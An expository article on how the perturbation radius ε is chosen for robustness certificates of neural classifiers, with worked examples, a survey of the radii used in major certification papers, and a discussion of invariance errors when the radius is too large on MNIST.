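# Choosing the perturbation radius for robustness certification

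## What a robustness certificate proves and where the radius enters

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, makes the same prediction for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers call that distance the perturbation radius and write it as ε (epsilon). The proof guarantees nothing about inputs farther away. It also does not determine how large ε should be, so someone has to choose it.

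Interest in robustness proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, trace the subject to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could get past a trained classifier by making a small, deliberate change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such inputs during training and teaches the model the right answer for them. It gives no guarantee, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training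 Verifiably Robust Models*, show a network that correctly classifies a handwritten eight. They ran a strong gradient-based attack on it, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the worst image the attack produced as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a two. A certificate has to rule out any such image, whether or not an attack would find it.

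### Balls, radii and accuracy

A radius only has meaning relative to a measure of distance, and two measures dominate the literature. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 around an image includes every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.1, even one in which every pixel is brighter by 0.1. Under the ℓ2 distance, the size of a change is its Euclidean length, so a large change to one value can be the same size as small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 (the full range of an ordinary image file), ten pixels by 80, or a thousand by 8. The norm ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, under the chosen measure.

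A certifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that a model's prediction is constant over a norm ball around an input. It is sound if it never claims a false proof. The critical epsilon of an input is the largest radius at which the prediction is in fact constant, which is the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. It does not depend on the certifier. (Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, call it the robust radius and set it to zero where the model misclassifies the original input.) For the common type of network built from ReLU units, deciding whether a prediction is constant over a given ball is NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time of finding the critical epsilon exactly grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Most certifiers instead compute a certified radius, the distance within which they can prove the prediction constant.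 If the certifier is sound, the certified radius never exceeds the critical epsilon, but it can be much smaller.

Each certificate covers one input. To describe a whole model, papers report certified accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves that the prediction stays constant out to ε. Suppose a test set has five inputs, and the model gets one wrong and classifies the other four correctly with certified radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Certified accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.4 and 20% at ε = 1.

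### A linear classifier by hand

A linear classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. It computes f(x) = sign(w·x + b), which means it multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts plus or minus according to the sign of the sum. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 1), the sum is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the prediction is plus.

How far can x move before the sum reaches zero? A move δ changes the sum by w·δ, which is at most the length of w times the length of δ, and it reaches that maximum when δ points directly along w or directly against it. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. Each unit of distance can therefore take at most 5 off the sum, and a sum of 8 lasts for

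$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|} = \frac{8}{5} = 1.6$$

units. The nearest point on the boundary is (2.04, −0.28), where the sum is exactly zero. Here the certified radius and the critical epsilon coincide, which almost never happens with deep networks. The number also depends on the measure of distance. Under ℓ∞ both coordinates can fall by the same amount t at once, which takes 7t off the sum, and the radius for the same classifier at the same input is 8/7, or about 1.14.

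Even this formula assumes exact arithmetic. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors to attack random linear classifiers. In more than half of their attempts, they found prediction-changing inputs inside the computed radius, at least when they also measured the size of the change with ordinary floating-point software. They fix this by carrying the rounding error through the calculation as an interval. The flaw is in the implementation, and fixing it does not determine what ε should be.

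### A radius set in advance

In bound propagation, a person fixes ε and the certifier answers "yes" or "not proved". Gowal and colleagues studied the simplest version, interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. At the input, a value x becomes [x − ε, x + ε]. Where a layer multiplies by a matrix of weights W and adds b, the certifier tracks the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the intervals:

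$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, acts on the two ends of an interval separately. At the output the certifier compares the lowest score that the correct class could have with the highest score that each other class could have. If the correct class still wins, no input in the ball can change the prediction.

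A network with two inputs can illustrate this. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and one score, s = h₁ + h₂ − 2. It predicts class A whenever s is positive. At x = (2, 1), the hidden units are 3 and 1, so s = 2.

With ε = 0.25 under ℓ∞, each input has half-width 0.25 and each hidden unit has half-width 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the hidden intervals are [2.5, 3.5] and [0.5, 1.5]. The ReLUs change nothing, since neither interval goes below zero. The score lies in [1, 3], which is entirely positive, so the certifier returns yes.

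With ε = 0.6, the intervals before the ReLUs are [1.8, 4.2] and [−0.2, 2.2], and the second ReLU turns its interval into [0, 2.2]. The resulting bounds on the score are [−0.2, 4.4], which include negative values, so the certifier returns "not proved". But the prediction is constant over this ball, because the score is never below 2x₁ − 2 and x₁ is at least 1.4, which gives a minimum of 0.8. The certifier can't prove this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on x₂. The lowest value of h₁ requires a small x₂ and the lowest value of h₂ requires a large one, so the two can't occur together.

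| ε (ℓ∞) | Lowest score by intervals | True lowest score | Certifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | not proved |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 | not proved |

The answer is the same at 0.6 and 1.2, though the prediction can change only at 1.2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a starker example, a network that computes x minus x. Its output is always 0, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the interval method returns [−1, 1]. Complete certifiers avoid such failures by checking cases exhaustively when necessary, which takes longer. When Gowal and colleagues used one to evaluate their models, they allowed ten minutes per image before falling back on a looser method, and they counted an image as attackable if that also failed.

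A certifier that checks a preset radius can also be used to compute one by running it repeatedly. Brau and colleagues describe this as bisection, which tries a smaller radius after a failure and a larger one after a success. For the small network above, bisection with the interval certifier would converge to 0.5, while the critical epsilon is 1. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up such a series of queries by reusing work. Because a smaller ball lies inside a larger one, any combination of internal states that the solver has ruled out for the larger ball is also impossible in the smaller.

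### A radius computed for each input

Randomized smoothing needs no ε as input. It starts from any classifier, the base classifier, and builds a new one. To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to x many times over and returns the class that the base classifier picks most often. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and its radius, an ℓ2 distance, is

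$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, and $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier picks the top class for a noisy copy of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

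The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving x by δ moves its noisy copies by the same amount, and some may land in another class. Among all base classifiers that pick the top class with probability at least $\underline{p_A}$ at x, Cohen and colleagues find the one for which that probability would drop the most after the move. It is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its probability of picking the top class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹($\underline{p_A}$) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹($\underline{p_A}$). The actual base classifier can do no worse, so it also keeps its majority for any such δ, regardless of how it works internally.

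In practice the exact probability is unknown, so the procedure estimates it. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to bound its probability from below with 99.9% confidence. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier assigns 90,300 of the 100,000 copies to the top class, the lower bound is about 0.900, Φ⁻¹(0.900) is about 1.28, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The procedure abstains if the lower bound is one half or less. The result has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the finite number of samples limits how large R can be.

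We can check the formula on the linear classifier from before. With noise of σ = 1, the sum w·x + b has mean 8 and standard deviation 5, so it is positive with probability Φ(8/5), about 0.945. Putting the exact probability into the formula gives R = 1.6 again.

Smoothing computes a radius for every input, but a person still has to choose σ with some radius in mind. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best σ was 0.25 for certifying at radius 0.5 and 1.00 for certifying at radius 3.0. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67% with the smaller σ and 44% with the larger. To report a certified accuracy, someone also has to choose the radius at which to measure it.

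The same applies to Lipschitz-bounded networks, the subject of the 2026 tutorial. A network is L-Lipschitz if its scores change by at most L times the change in the input. The gap between its top two scores, divided by √2·L, is then a certified ℓ2 radius, which takes one run of the model to compute. (The linear example used the same kind of calculation, dividing a score of 8 by a greatest rate of change of 5.) The certified radii are large enough to be useful only if training pushes the scores apart, and the training losses that Brau and colleagues describe typically contain a target ε that a person has set.

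### Constant is not the same as correct

Brau and colleagues state that their definition establishes stability, not correctness. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything, for example, has an unlimited critical epsilon at every input. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate proves that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require the true answer at the moment of use, which no current method comes close to providing.

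Certified accuracy fixes part of this. It counts an input only if the model classifies the centre of the ball correctly, and Zhai and colleagues accordingly split the error at ε into inputs that the model misclassifies and inputs that it classifies correctly but with too small a certified radius. Using the measure still means assuming that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball as at its centre. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows how this assumption arises. It defines an adversarial example as an altered image that a human cannot tell from the original, then observes that papers frequently assume any two images within distance ε are indistinguishable in this way. Whether a human can tell two such images apart depends on ε.

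So what a certificate means depends a good deal on the size of ε. According to Brau and colleagues, robustness and certification both "require committing to what 'small' means". Two quantities are relevant to that choice, and neither is a property of the model.

The label-preserving radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different correct label. The correct label is the answer that the task's specification or competent human judges would give, regardless of the model's output. If ε is larger than this radius, the ball contains inputs on which the model should change its answer, and a certificate would prove that it does not.

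The other is the required radius, the smallest radius whose ball contains every change the application must withstand. One such change is sensor noise, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives as a reason for wanting verification. If ε is smaller than the required radius, a valid certificate can still miss changes that will occur. Identifying those changes takes knowledge of the application. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls for a domain expert to state the properties worth proving. It also reports a common view among verification researchers that specification is harder than verification.

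The linear classifier from the earlier example has a critical epsilon of 1.6 at x = (3, 1). Suppose the task's specification calls for "plus" only when the first coordinate is above 2. The nearest input with a different correct label is then (2, 1), so the label-preserving radius is 1. Suppose also that the sensor behind the inputs can be off by up to 0.3 in each coordinate. The required radius is the length of the largest combined error, 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. Any ε from 0.42 up to just under 1 makes sense. A certificate at 0.2 would leave out some of the sensor's errors. A certificate at 1.5 would be sound, but it would prove, among other things, that the classifier answers "plus" at (1.9, 1), where the correct answer is "minus".

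With a worse sensor, off by up to 0.8 in each coordinate, the required ℓ2 radius rises to 1.13. A ball that large reaches the corners of the square of possible errors, but it also extends past 2 in the first coordinate, so no ℓ2 radius is both large enough and small enough. Yet the sensor's errors never take the first coordinate below 2.2, so the correct answer never changes. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.8 fits the errors exactly, and the classifier is constant over all of it because its ℓ∞ critical epsilon is 1.14.

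## The radii used in the main certification papers and the reasons given for them

In the last example, the linear classifier's specification and sensor determined a usable range of radii. The image collections on which researchers develop certifiers come with neither. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. No application determines what a classifier of these images has to withstand, yet every certified result on them needs an ε.

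A few values recur: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all under ℓ∞ with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary image file, 8/255 is eight steps of brightness and 0.1 is about 25. Researchers had little reason for picking these particular numbers. The main papers give reasons for using norm balls and for adopting a value that others had used, but they rarely use the images to justify the size of the radius.

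### Changes too small to see

Papers usually start from the requirement that the altered input look the same as the original. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, concede that "imperceptible" is hard to define formally and call a limit on the ℓ∞ distance a "commonly-used proxy" for it. They justify the proxy on the grounds that nobody knew how to build an accurate image classifier that resisted even these restricted changes. This is a fair reason for studying ℓ∞ balls, but not for choosing 0.1, the radius of their main result, over 0.05 or 0.2.

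Their mathematics doesn't favour 0.1 either. They certify networks with one hidden layer. Let f(x) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that f(x) is negative when the network is right. Their bound is

$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{4}K \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ in the ball},$$

where K comes from an optimisation over the network's weights. K doesn't depend on the input or on ε, so one computation per pair of classes serves for every image and every radius. If f(x) is −2 and K is 40, the certificate against that wrong class holds for any ε below 0.2, and nothing special happens at 0.1. The training objective contains no ε at all, only a penalty on K. The value came in when the researchers tuned the strength of that penalty and their other settings, which they did by attacking the networks at ε = 0.1.

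Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, put ε directly into the training loss. They used 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.01 on SVHN, and 0.05 on smartphone data for recognising human activities. They don't say why they chose these radii. In their conclusion, they remark that ℓ∞-bounded examples make a compelling picture of images that look "identical" to existing ones. This helps explain the radii for digit images, but it can't explain the radius for the smartphone data, which aren't images.

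Training a good network and measuring how far its predictions hold seems to be a poor way to choose the radius, because the result mostly depends on the radius used in training. Wong and Kolter computed the largest ε that their method could certify for each test digit, which took five or six steps of Newton's method. The value was around 0.007 for digits that an ordinary network classified correctly, and around 0.1 for the network they had trained at ε = 0.1. They expected the second result because they had trained the network for that radius.

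The researchers who set these values also said the question was open. Wong and Kolter point to attacks that fall outside any small ℓ∞ ball, such as manufactured glasses that defeat face recognition or simple rotations of an image, and they say much work remains to understand which examples a classifier should resist. A follow-up paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong et al., 2018), lists the same problem among the major challenges for the field.

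### The radius as a test setting

In other papers, ε is simply a test parameter to vary. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most of the properties they checked involve no norm ball. One is that the network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and this description determines the set of inputs to check. They had no such description for adversarial robustness. They tested one network at five "arbitrary points", using five ℓ∞ radii between 0.01 and 0.1.

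Three of the points held at every radius. At the first point, the solver proved that the prediction stays constant within a radius of 0.025 but found an input that changes it within 0.05. The fourth point also failed somewhere between those two values. Katz and colleagues conclude that robustness will differ from input to input and that acceptable thresholds will "need to be set individually". Their paper, one of the earliest in this group, therefore advises against a single radius but doesn't say how to set the individual ones.

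Their timings show why the choice also depends on the radii a certifier can handle. For the fifth point, on a network with 300 ReLU units, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. A tenfold increase in radius made the proof take more than two thousand times as long. Some methods stop working at larger radii. Raghunathan and colleagues describe an earlier certificate that requires the network to behave as a single linear function across the whole ball, but the balls were too big for that at the radii they wanted to study.

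On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and chose ε = 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even then, their network misclassified 84.04% of unaltered photographs, against 48.84% for ordinary training, and they could not certify a correct classification for 93.87%. They present this as the first non-trivial ℓ∞ guarantee on ImageNet "even for small perturbations". It is non-trivial because a network that always gave the same answer would be wrong on 99.9% of the thousand-class task. The radius could hardly be smaller and still allow a change to a stored image, so the limits of the method explain the choice better than any threat does.

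*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepPoly, a certifier that bounds each unit of a network by linear expressions as well as by an interval. The paper refers to a ball with "a given epsilon"; DeepPoly takes the radius as an input, as one would expect of a general-purpose tool. The paper also certifies rotations, starting from an ℓ∞ ball around the image and covering every rotation up to some angle. Someone has to choose the angle as well, but an angle can at least be compared with how far a camera might tilt.

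Cohen and colleagues do more than most to convey how large their radii are, but they do not argue that any of them is large enough. They report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49%, 37%, 19% and 12% at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and give pixel equivalents for radius 1.0. These radii can be compared with the ℓ∞ values by considering a change of the same size to every colour value. An ordinary ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the ℓ2 length of such a change is √150,528, or about 388, times its size. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a uniform change of about a third of a brightness step (1/255), and a radius of 3.0 allows one of just under two steps.

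Cohen and colleagues also address the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee at higher resolution. If someone enlarges a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 by 4 block, any change to the small image appears sixteen times in the large one. The change looks the same and has the same ℓ∞ size, but its ℓ2 length is four times as great. They reply that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can grow with the resolution, and the certified radius with it. An ℓ2 radius therefore means little unless the resolution is reported with it.

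| Work | Data | Norm | ε | Reason given with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | ACAS Xu | ℓ∞ | 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | None for the values; thresholds need setting individually |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | Norm is a proxy for imperceptibility; none for 0.1 |
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | None |
| Wong and Kolter | Smartphone activity data; SVHN | ℓ∞ | 0.05; 0.01 | None |
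| Wong and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1, 0.3 | Earlier certified result at 0.1; none for 0.3 |
| Wong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255, 8/255 | Earlier certified result at 2/255; 8/255 typical of work on attacks |
| Wong and colleagues | MNIST; CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.58; 36/255 | Roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 and 2/255 |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0 to 0.45 | Covers a wide range |
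| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10; SVHN | ℓ∞ | 2/255, 8/255; 0.01 | Comparison with earlier methods |
| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet at 64 × 64 | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | First non-trivial guarantee, even at a small radius |
| Singh and colleagues | MNIST illustration | ℓ∞ | "a given epsilon" | The user supplies it |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | None for the values; scale explained in pixels |

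### How the ℓ∞ values spread

On MNIST, the radius of 0.3 comes from research on attacks. Madry and colleagues published an influential form of adversarial training in 2017. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the resulting MNIST network had an error of 11% at ε = 0.3 under the strongest of several attacks, and they treat that figure as a rough limit on how well a certified network might do. They trained their own adversarial baseline with changes of up to 0.3, but used 0.1 for tuning and for their main certificate.

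Later certification papers then took the smaller value, 0.1, from earlier ones. Wong and Kolter's work appeared shortly after a first version of the paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, and the two groups compared their methods at 0.1. Wong and colleagues improved on "the best previous bound" for the same ε, and Gowal and colleagues improved on theirs. None of these papers gives a source for 0.1 from outside this group of papers.

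Both CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255 and 2/255, have precedents in earlier work. Wong and colleagues describe 8/255 as the radius that empirical work typically considers, and cite the defence of Madry and colleagues, which had an error of 53% under attack at that radius. The precedent for 2/255 is a 2018 certified result by Dvijotham and colleagues, whose method did not certify a correct answer for 80% of test images.

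The papers don't explain why they also use a radius of 2/255, four times smaller than the 8/255 already standard in the attack literature, but the results suggest that 8/255 may have been too difficult to be the only test. With the best single network of Wong and colleagues, the certified error (the share of test images not proved correct throughout the ball) was 46.11% at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. The same network's error on unaltered images rose from 31.72% to 71.33%, so most of the failures at 8/255 were images it misclassified even without an attack.

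Part of the damage comes from the training method. In a two-layer network, the loss of Wong and colleagues penalises the weights with a strength proportional to ε. If ε is large, the penalty outweighs the benefit of fitting the data, and many of the weights become exactly zero. On MNIST too, the error of their large network on unaltered digits rose from 1.08% at ε = 0.1 to 12.61% at ε = 0.3. Smaller radii were probably attractive because certified networks were still useful at those radii.

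The MNIST radii are about ten times those for CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter remark that turning every pixel fully black or fully white is a reasonable defence on MNIST, which suggests an explanation. If an image's pixels are all zeros and ones, this rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5. The same defence does not suit photographs, which depend on intermediate shades. The difference in radii thus seems to reflect a difference between the datasets, although none of these papers derives either radius from the data.

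A single result can involve two radii, one for training and one for testing. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at radii from 0 to 0.45. Their best certified result at 0.1 came from a network trained at 0.2, and their best at 0.2 came from a network trained at 0.4. They explain that networks generalise better when trained at a larger radius than the one tested. Because they raised the training radius to improve scores, it doesn't show how large a perturbation they believed an image could undergo.

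### Recomputing the ℓ2 values

For ℓ2 distances, Wong and colleagues do give a rule. They pick the ℓ2 radius so that the ball has approximately the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball already in use, and convert with

$$\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi}}\;\epsilon_\infty,$$

where d is the number of input values. They describe the conversion as an overapproximation within a constant factor. For MNIST they report 1.58, to match ε = 0.1, and for CIFAR-10 they report 36/255, to match 2/255.

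The exact conversion follows from the formulas for the two volumes. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of 2ε∞, so its volume is (2ε∞)^d. An ℓ2 ball has volume π^(d/2) ε₂^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Setting the two equal gives

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{2\,\epsilon_\infty}{\sqrt{\pi}}\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right)^{1/d}.$$

| Data and count | d | ε∞ | Quick conversion | Exact equal volume | Reported ε₂ |
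|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, all colour values | 3,072 | 2/255 | 62.5/255 | 53.7/255 | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel positions only | 1,024 | 2/255 | 36.1/255 | 31.1/255 | 36/255 |

On MNIST, the reported radius comes from the quick conversion and is 16% larger than the exact one. This is the constant factor in their caveat. The difference in radius is small, but volume scales with the radius to the power of the dimension, which is 784 for MNIST, so the ball with the reported radius has 1.16^784, or more than 10^50, times the volume of the exact one.

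The CIFAR-10 radius has a different problem. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d should be 3,072, and the quick conversion then gives 62.5/255. It gives the reported 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. The most likely explanation is that somebody left out the three colour channels, but Wong and colleagues don't print the calculation, so this is an inference. The reported radius is a third smaller than the exact value for the full input, whereas the MNIST radius is too large.

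Even an exact match in volume would be a weak argument for a radius, because a certificate has to rule out every bad input, including a single one in a far corner, and volume doesn't measure that. Ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST digit is a cube. For an image picked at random from this cube, each of the 784 pixel changes lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and its square averages 0.01/3. The ℓ2 length of the whole change is therefore usually close to √(784 × 0.01/3), or 1.62. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.36 has the same volume as the cube but contains almost none of it, and even the ball of radius 1.58 contains less than a tenth. The ℓ2 ball instead contains changes that the cube excludes, such as one pixel going from black to white.

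Wong and colleagues also report that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart in ℓ2 distance. Since 1.58 is a little under half of that, balls of this radius around two digits in the dataset can't overlap. This has more to do with the task, but they offer it as an observation about a radius they had already chosen.

### The case for keeping the same values

The best argument for conventional radii is that they let researchers compare methods. A certified error can't be interpreted without its ε, and two certified errors at different values of ε give very little evidence about which method is better. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the certified error fell from 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues to 5.82% for Wong and Kolter, then to 3.67% for a single network of Wong and colleagues and 2.23% for Gowal and colleagues. If each group had derived its own radius, nobody could have seen that progress from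 the results. For comparing methods, the exact value hardly matters as long as everyone uses it and the task is neither trivial nor impossible at that radius.

Using the same ε isn't enough for a fair comparison, though. Much of the first drop came from the architecture, because Raghunathan and colleagues' method was limited to one hidden layer. When Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same shape with their own method, its certified error was 26%.

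The choice of certifier matters even more. At ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues' certificate gave an upper bound of 35% on the error of their own network, while Wong and Kolter's certificate gave 99% for the same network. For Wong and Kolter's network, the bound was 26% with their own certificate and 93% with Raghunathan and colleagues'. Training had fitted each network to its own certifier. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN by evaluating networks with a complete certifier that was not part of either training method.

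The value of ε can also decide which method wins. On CIFAR-10 the two conventional radii give opposite rankings:

| Certified error on CIFAR-10 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, best single network | 46.11% | 78.22% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 49.98% | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues report that their method does worse than the older one at 2/255 and say that, in their experience, the older method is more effective at small radii. Their MNIST curves show the same pattern, with the older method competitive at small ε and falling behind quickly as ε grows. Someone choosing between the two for a real system would have to know which radius the system needs, which can't be determined from a benchmark convention.

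## When the radius is too large: predictions that should have changed

When nobody knows which radius a system needs, choosing a large one can favor models that keep predictions they should change. On MNIST, researchers pushed the radius to 0.4 and beyond, and treated higher certified accuracy at a larger radius as a better result. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) found that a model can score well at such radii by ignoring changes that turn one digit into another.

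### Two kinds of error

An ordinary adversarial example causes a sensitivity error, in which the classifier changes its prediction although the correct label is the same. A classifier can also make an invariance error, by keeping its prediction when an alteration to the input changes the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that a robust model still classifies as a 3. They call a model excessively invariant if its predictions stay the same under changes that matter to the task.

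If a model classifies an input correctly, a certificate rules out sensitivity errors in the ball around it. It doesn't rule out invariance errors, and beyond a certain radius it guarantees them. For an input x with correct label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{the correct label of } x+\Delta \text{ is neither } y \text{ nor } \bot\}.$$

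Here Δ is a change to the input, and ⊥ stands for inputs with no correct label, such as a smudge nobody would read as a digit. This is the label-preserving radius, provided an unreadable image doesn't count as having a different label.

Let x₂ be the nearest input to x with a different correct label, so that its distance from x is ε*(x). Suppose a certifier proves that the model's prediction is constant over a ball around x of radius ε*(x) or more. The model then gives x and x₂ the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them. This holds for any model. A stronger certifier can't help, because it would only prove that the model makes this mistake around more inputs.

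A radius below ε*(x) avoids the forced error, but it may leave out changes that should not affect the prediction. Suppose x₁ has the same label y as x, while x₂ is closer to x but has a different label. Any ball around x that contains x₁ also contains x₂. If the radius is small enough to exclude both, the model may misclassify x₁. If it is large enough to include both, a model that is robust over the ball and right about x must misclassify x₂. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance misaligned with the correct labels when such cases exist. The linear classifier with the worse sensor had this problem under ℓ2, and a ball of another shape solved it.

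They conclude that aiming for robustness within norm balls "may be inherently futile" as a way to make models robust to arbitrary adversarial examples. But a norm ball with a radius below ε*(x) may still be enough for an application that never produces anything like x₁.

### The altered digits

The forced error matters in practice only if researchers use radii that reach ε*(x). Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset with models trained to be robust at large radii at the time.

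Their automatic method takes a test digit and searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class. To find closer matches, it also tries rotating the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. For ℓ∞, it considers only target classes that tend to give convincing results (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4), and it moves the test digit's pixels towards the target's as far as ε allows.

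They also used the ℓ0 distance, which counts the changed pixels. In this version, the method finds the pixels that differ substantially between the two digits, groups them into clusters and tries changing only some of them. It then uses a generative model to pick the candidate that looks most like a real digit. The successful ℓ0 images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

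The researchers made 100 images for each norm in this way, with ℓ∞ versions at limits of 0.3 and 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label that differed from the original.

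| Altered digits | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |

Careless judging can't explain these numbers. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The percentages are minimum estimates of how often the ball around a digit contains a different digit, because a failed alteration doesn't prove that no successful one exists. At ε = 0.4, the person with the image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the algorithm, so the algorithm's figure of 37% was far too low.

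Lower contrast probably explains much of the jump from 26% to 88%. At ε = 0.3, a white pixel can darken to 0.7 and a black one can brighten to 0.3, so a white stroke on a black background keeps a contrast of at least 0.4. At ε = 0.4, the contrast can fall to 0.2, which makes it much easier to hide an old stroke while drawing a new one.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 automatic images at that radius, including those that people still read as the original digit. The network gave the original label for 96% of them and matched the human judges' labels on 63% (their paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it matched the judges' labels on 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits.

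A model that ignored every alteration would have done the same. The judges saw a new digit in 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand, so keeping the original answer is correct for the remaining 63% and 12%.

The proof correctly shows that, for 87% of the test digits, the network gives the dataset's label to every image in the ball. But the specification was wrong, because it required the original label even for images that the perturbation had turned into other digits.

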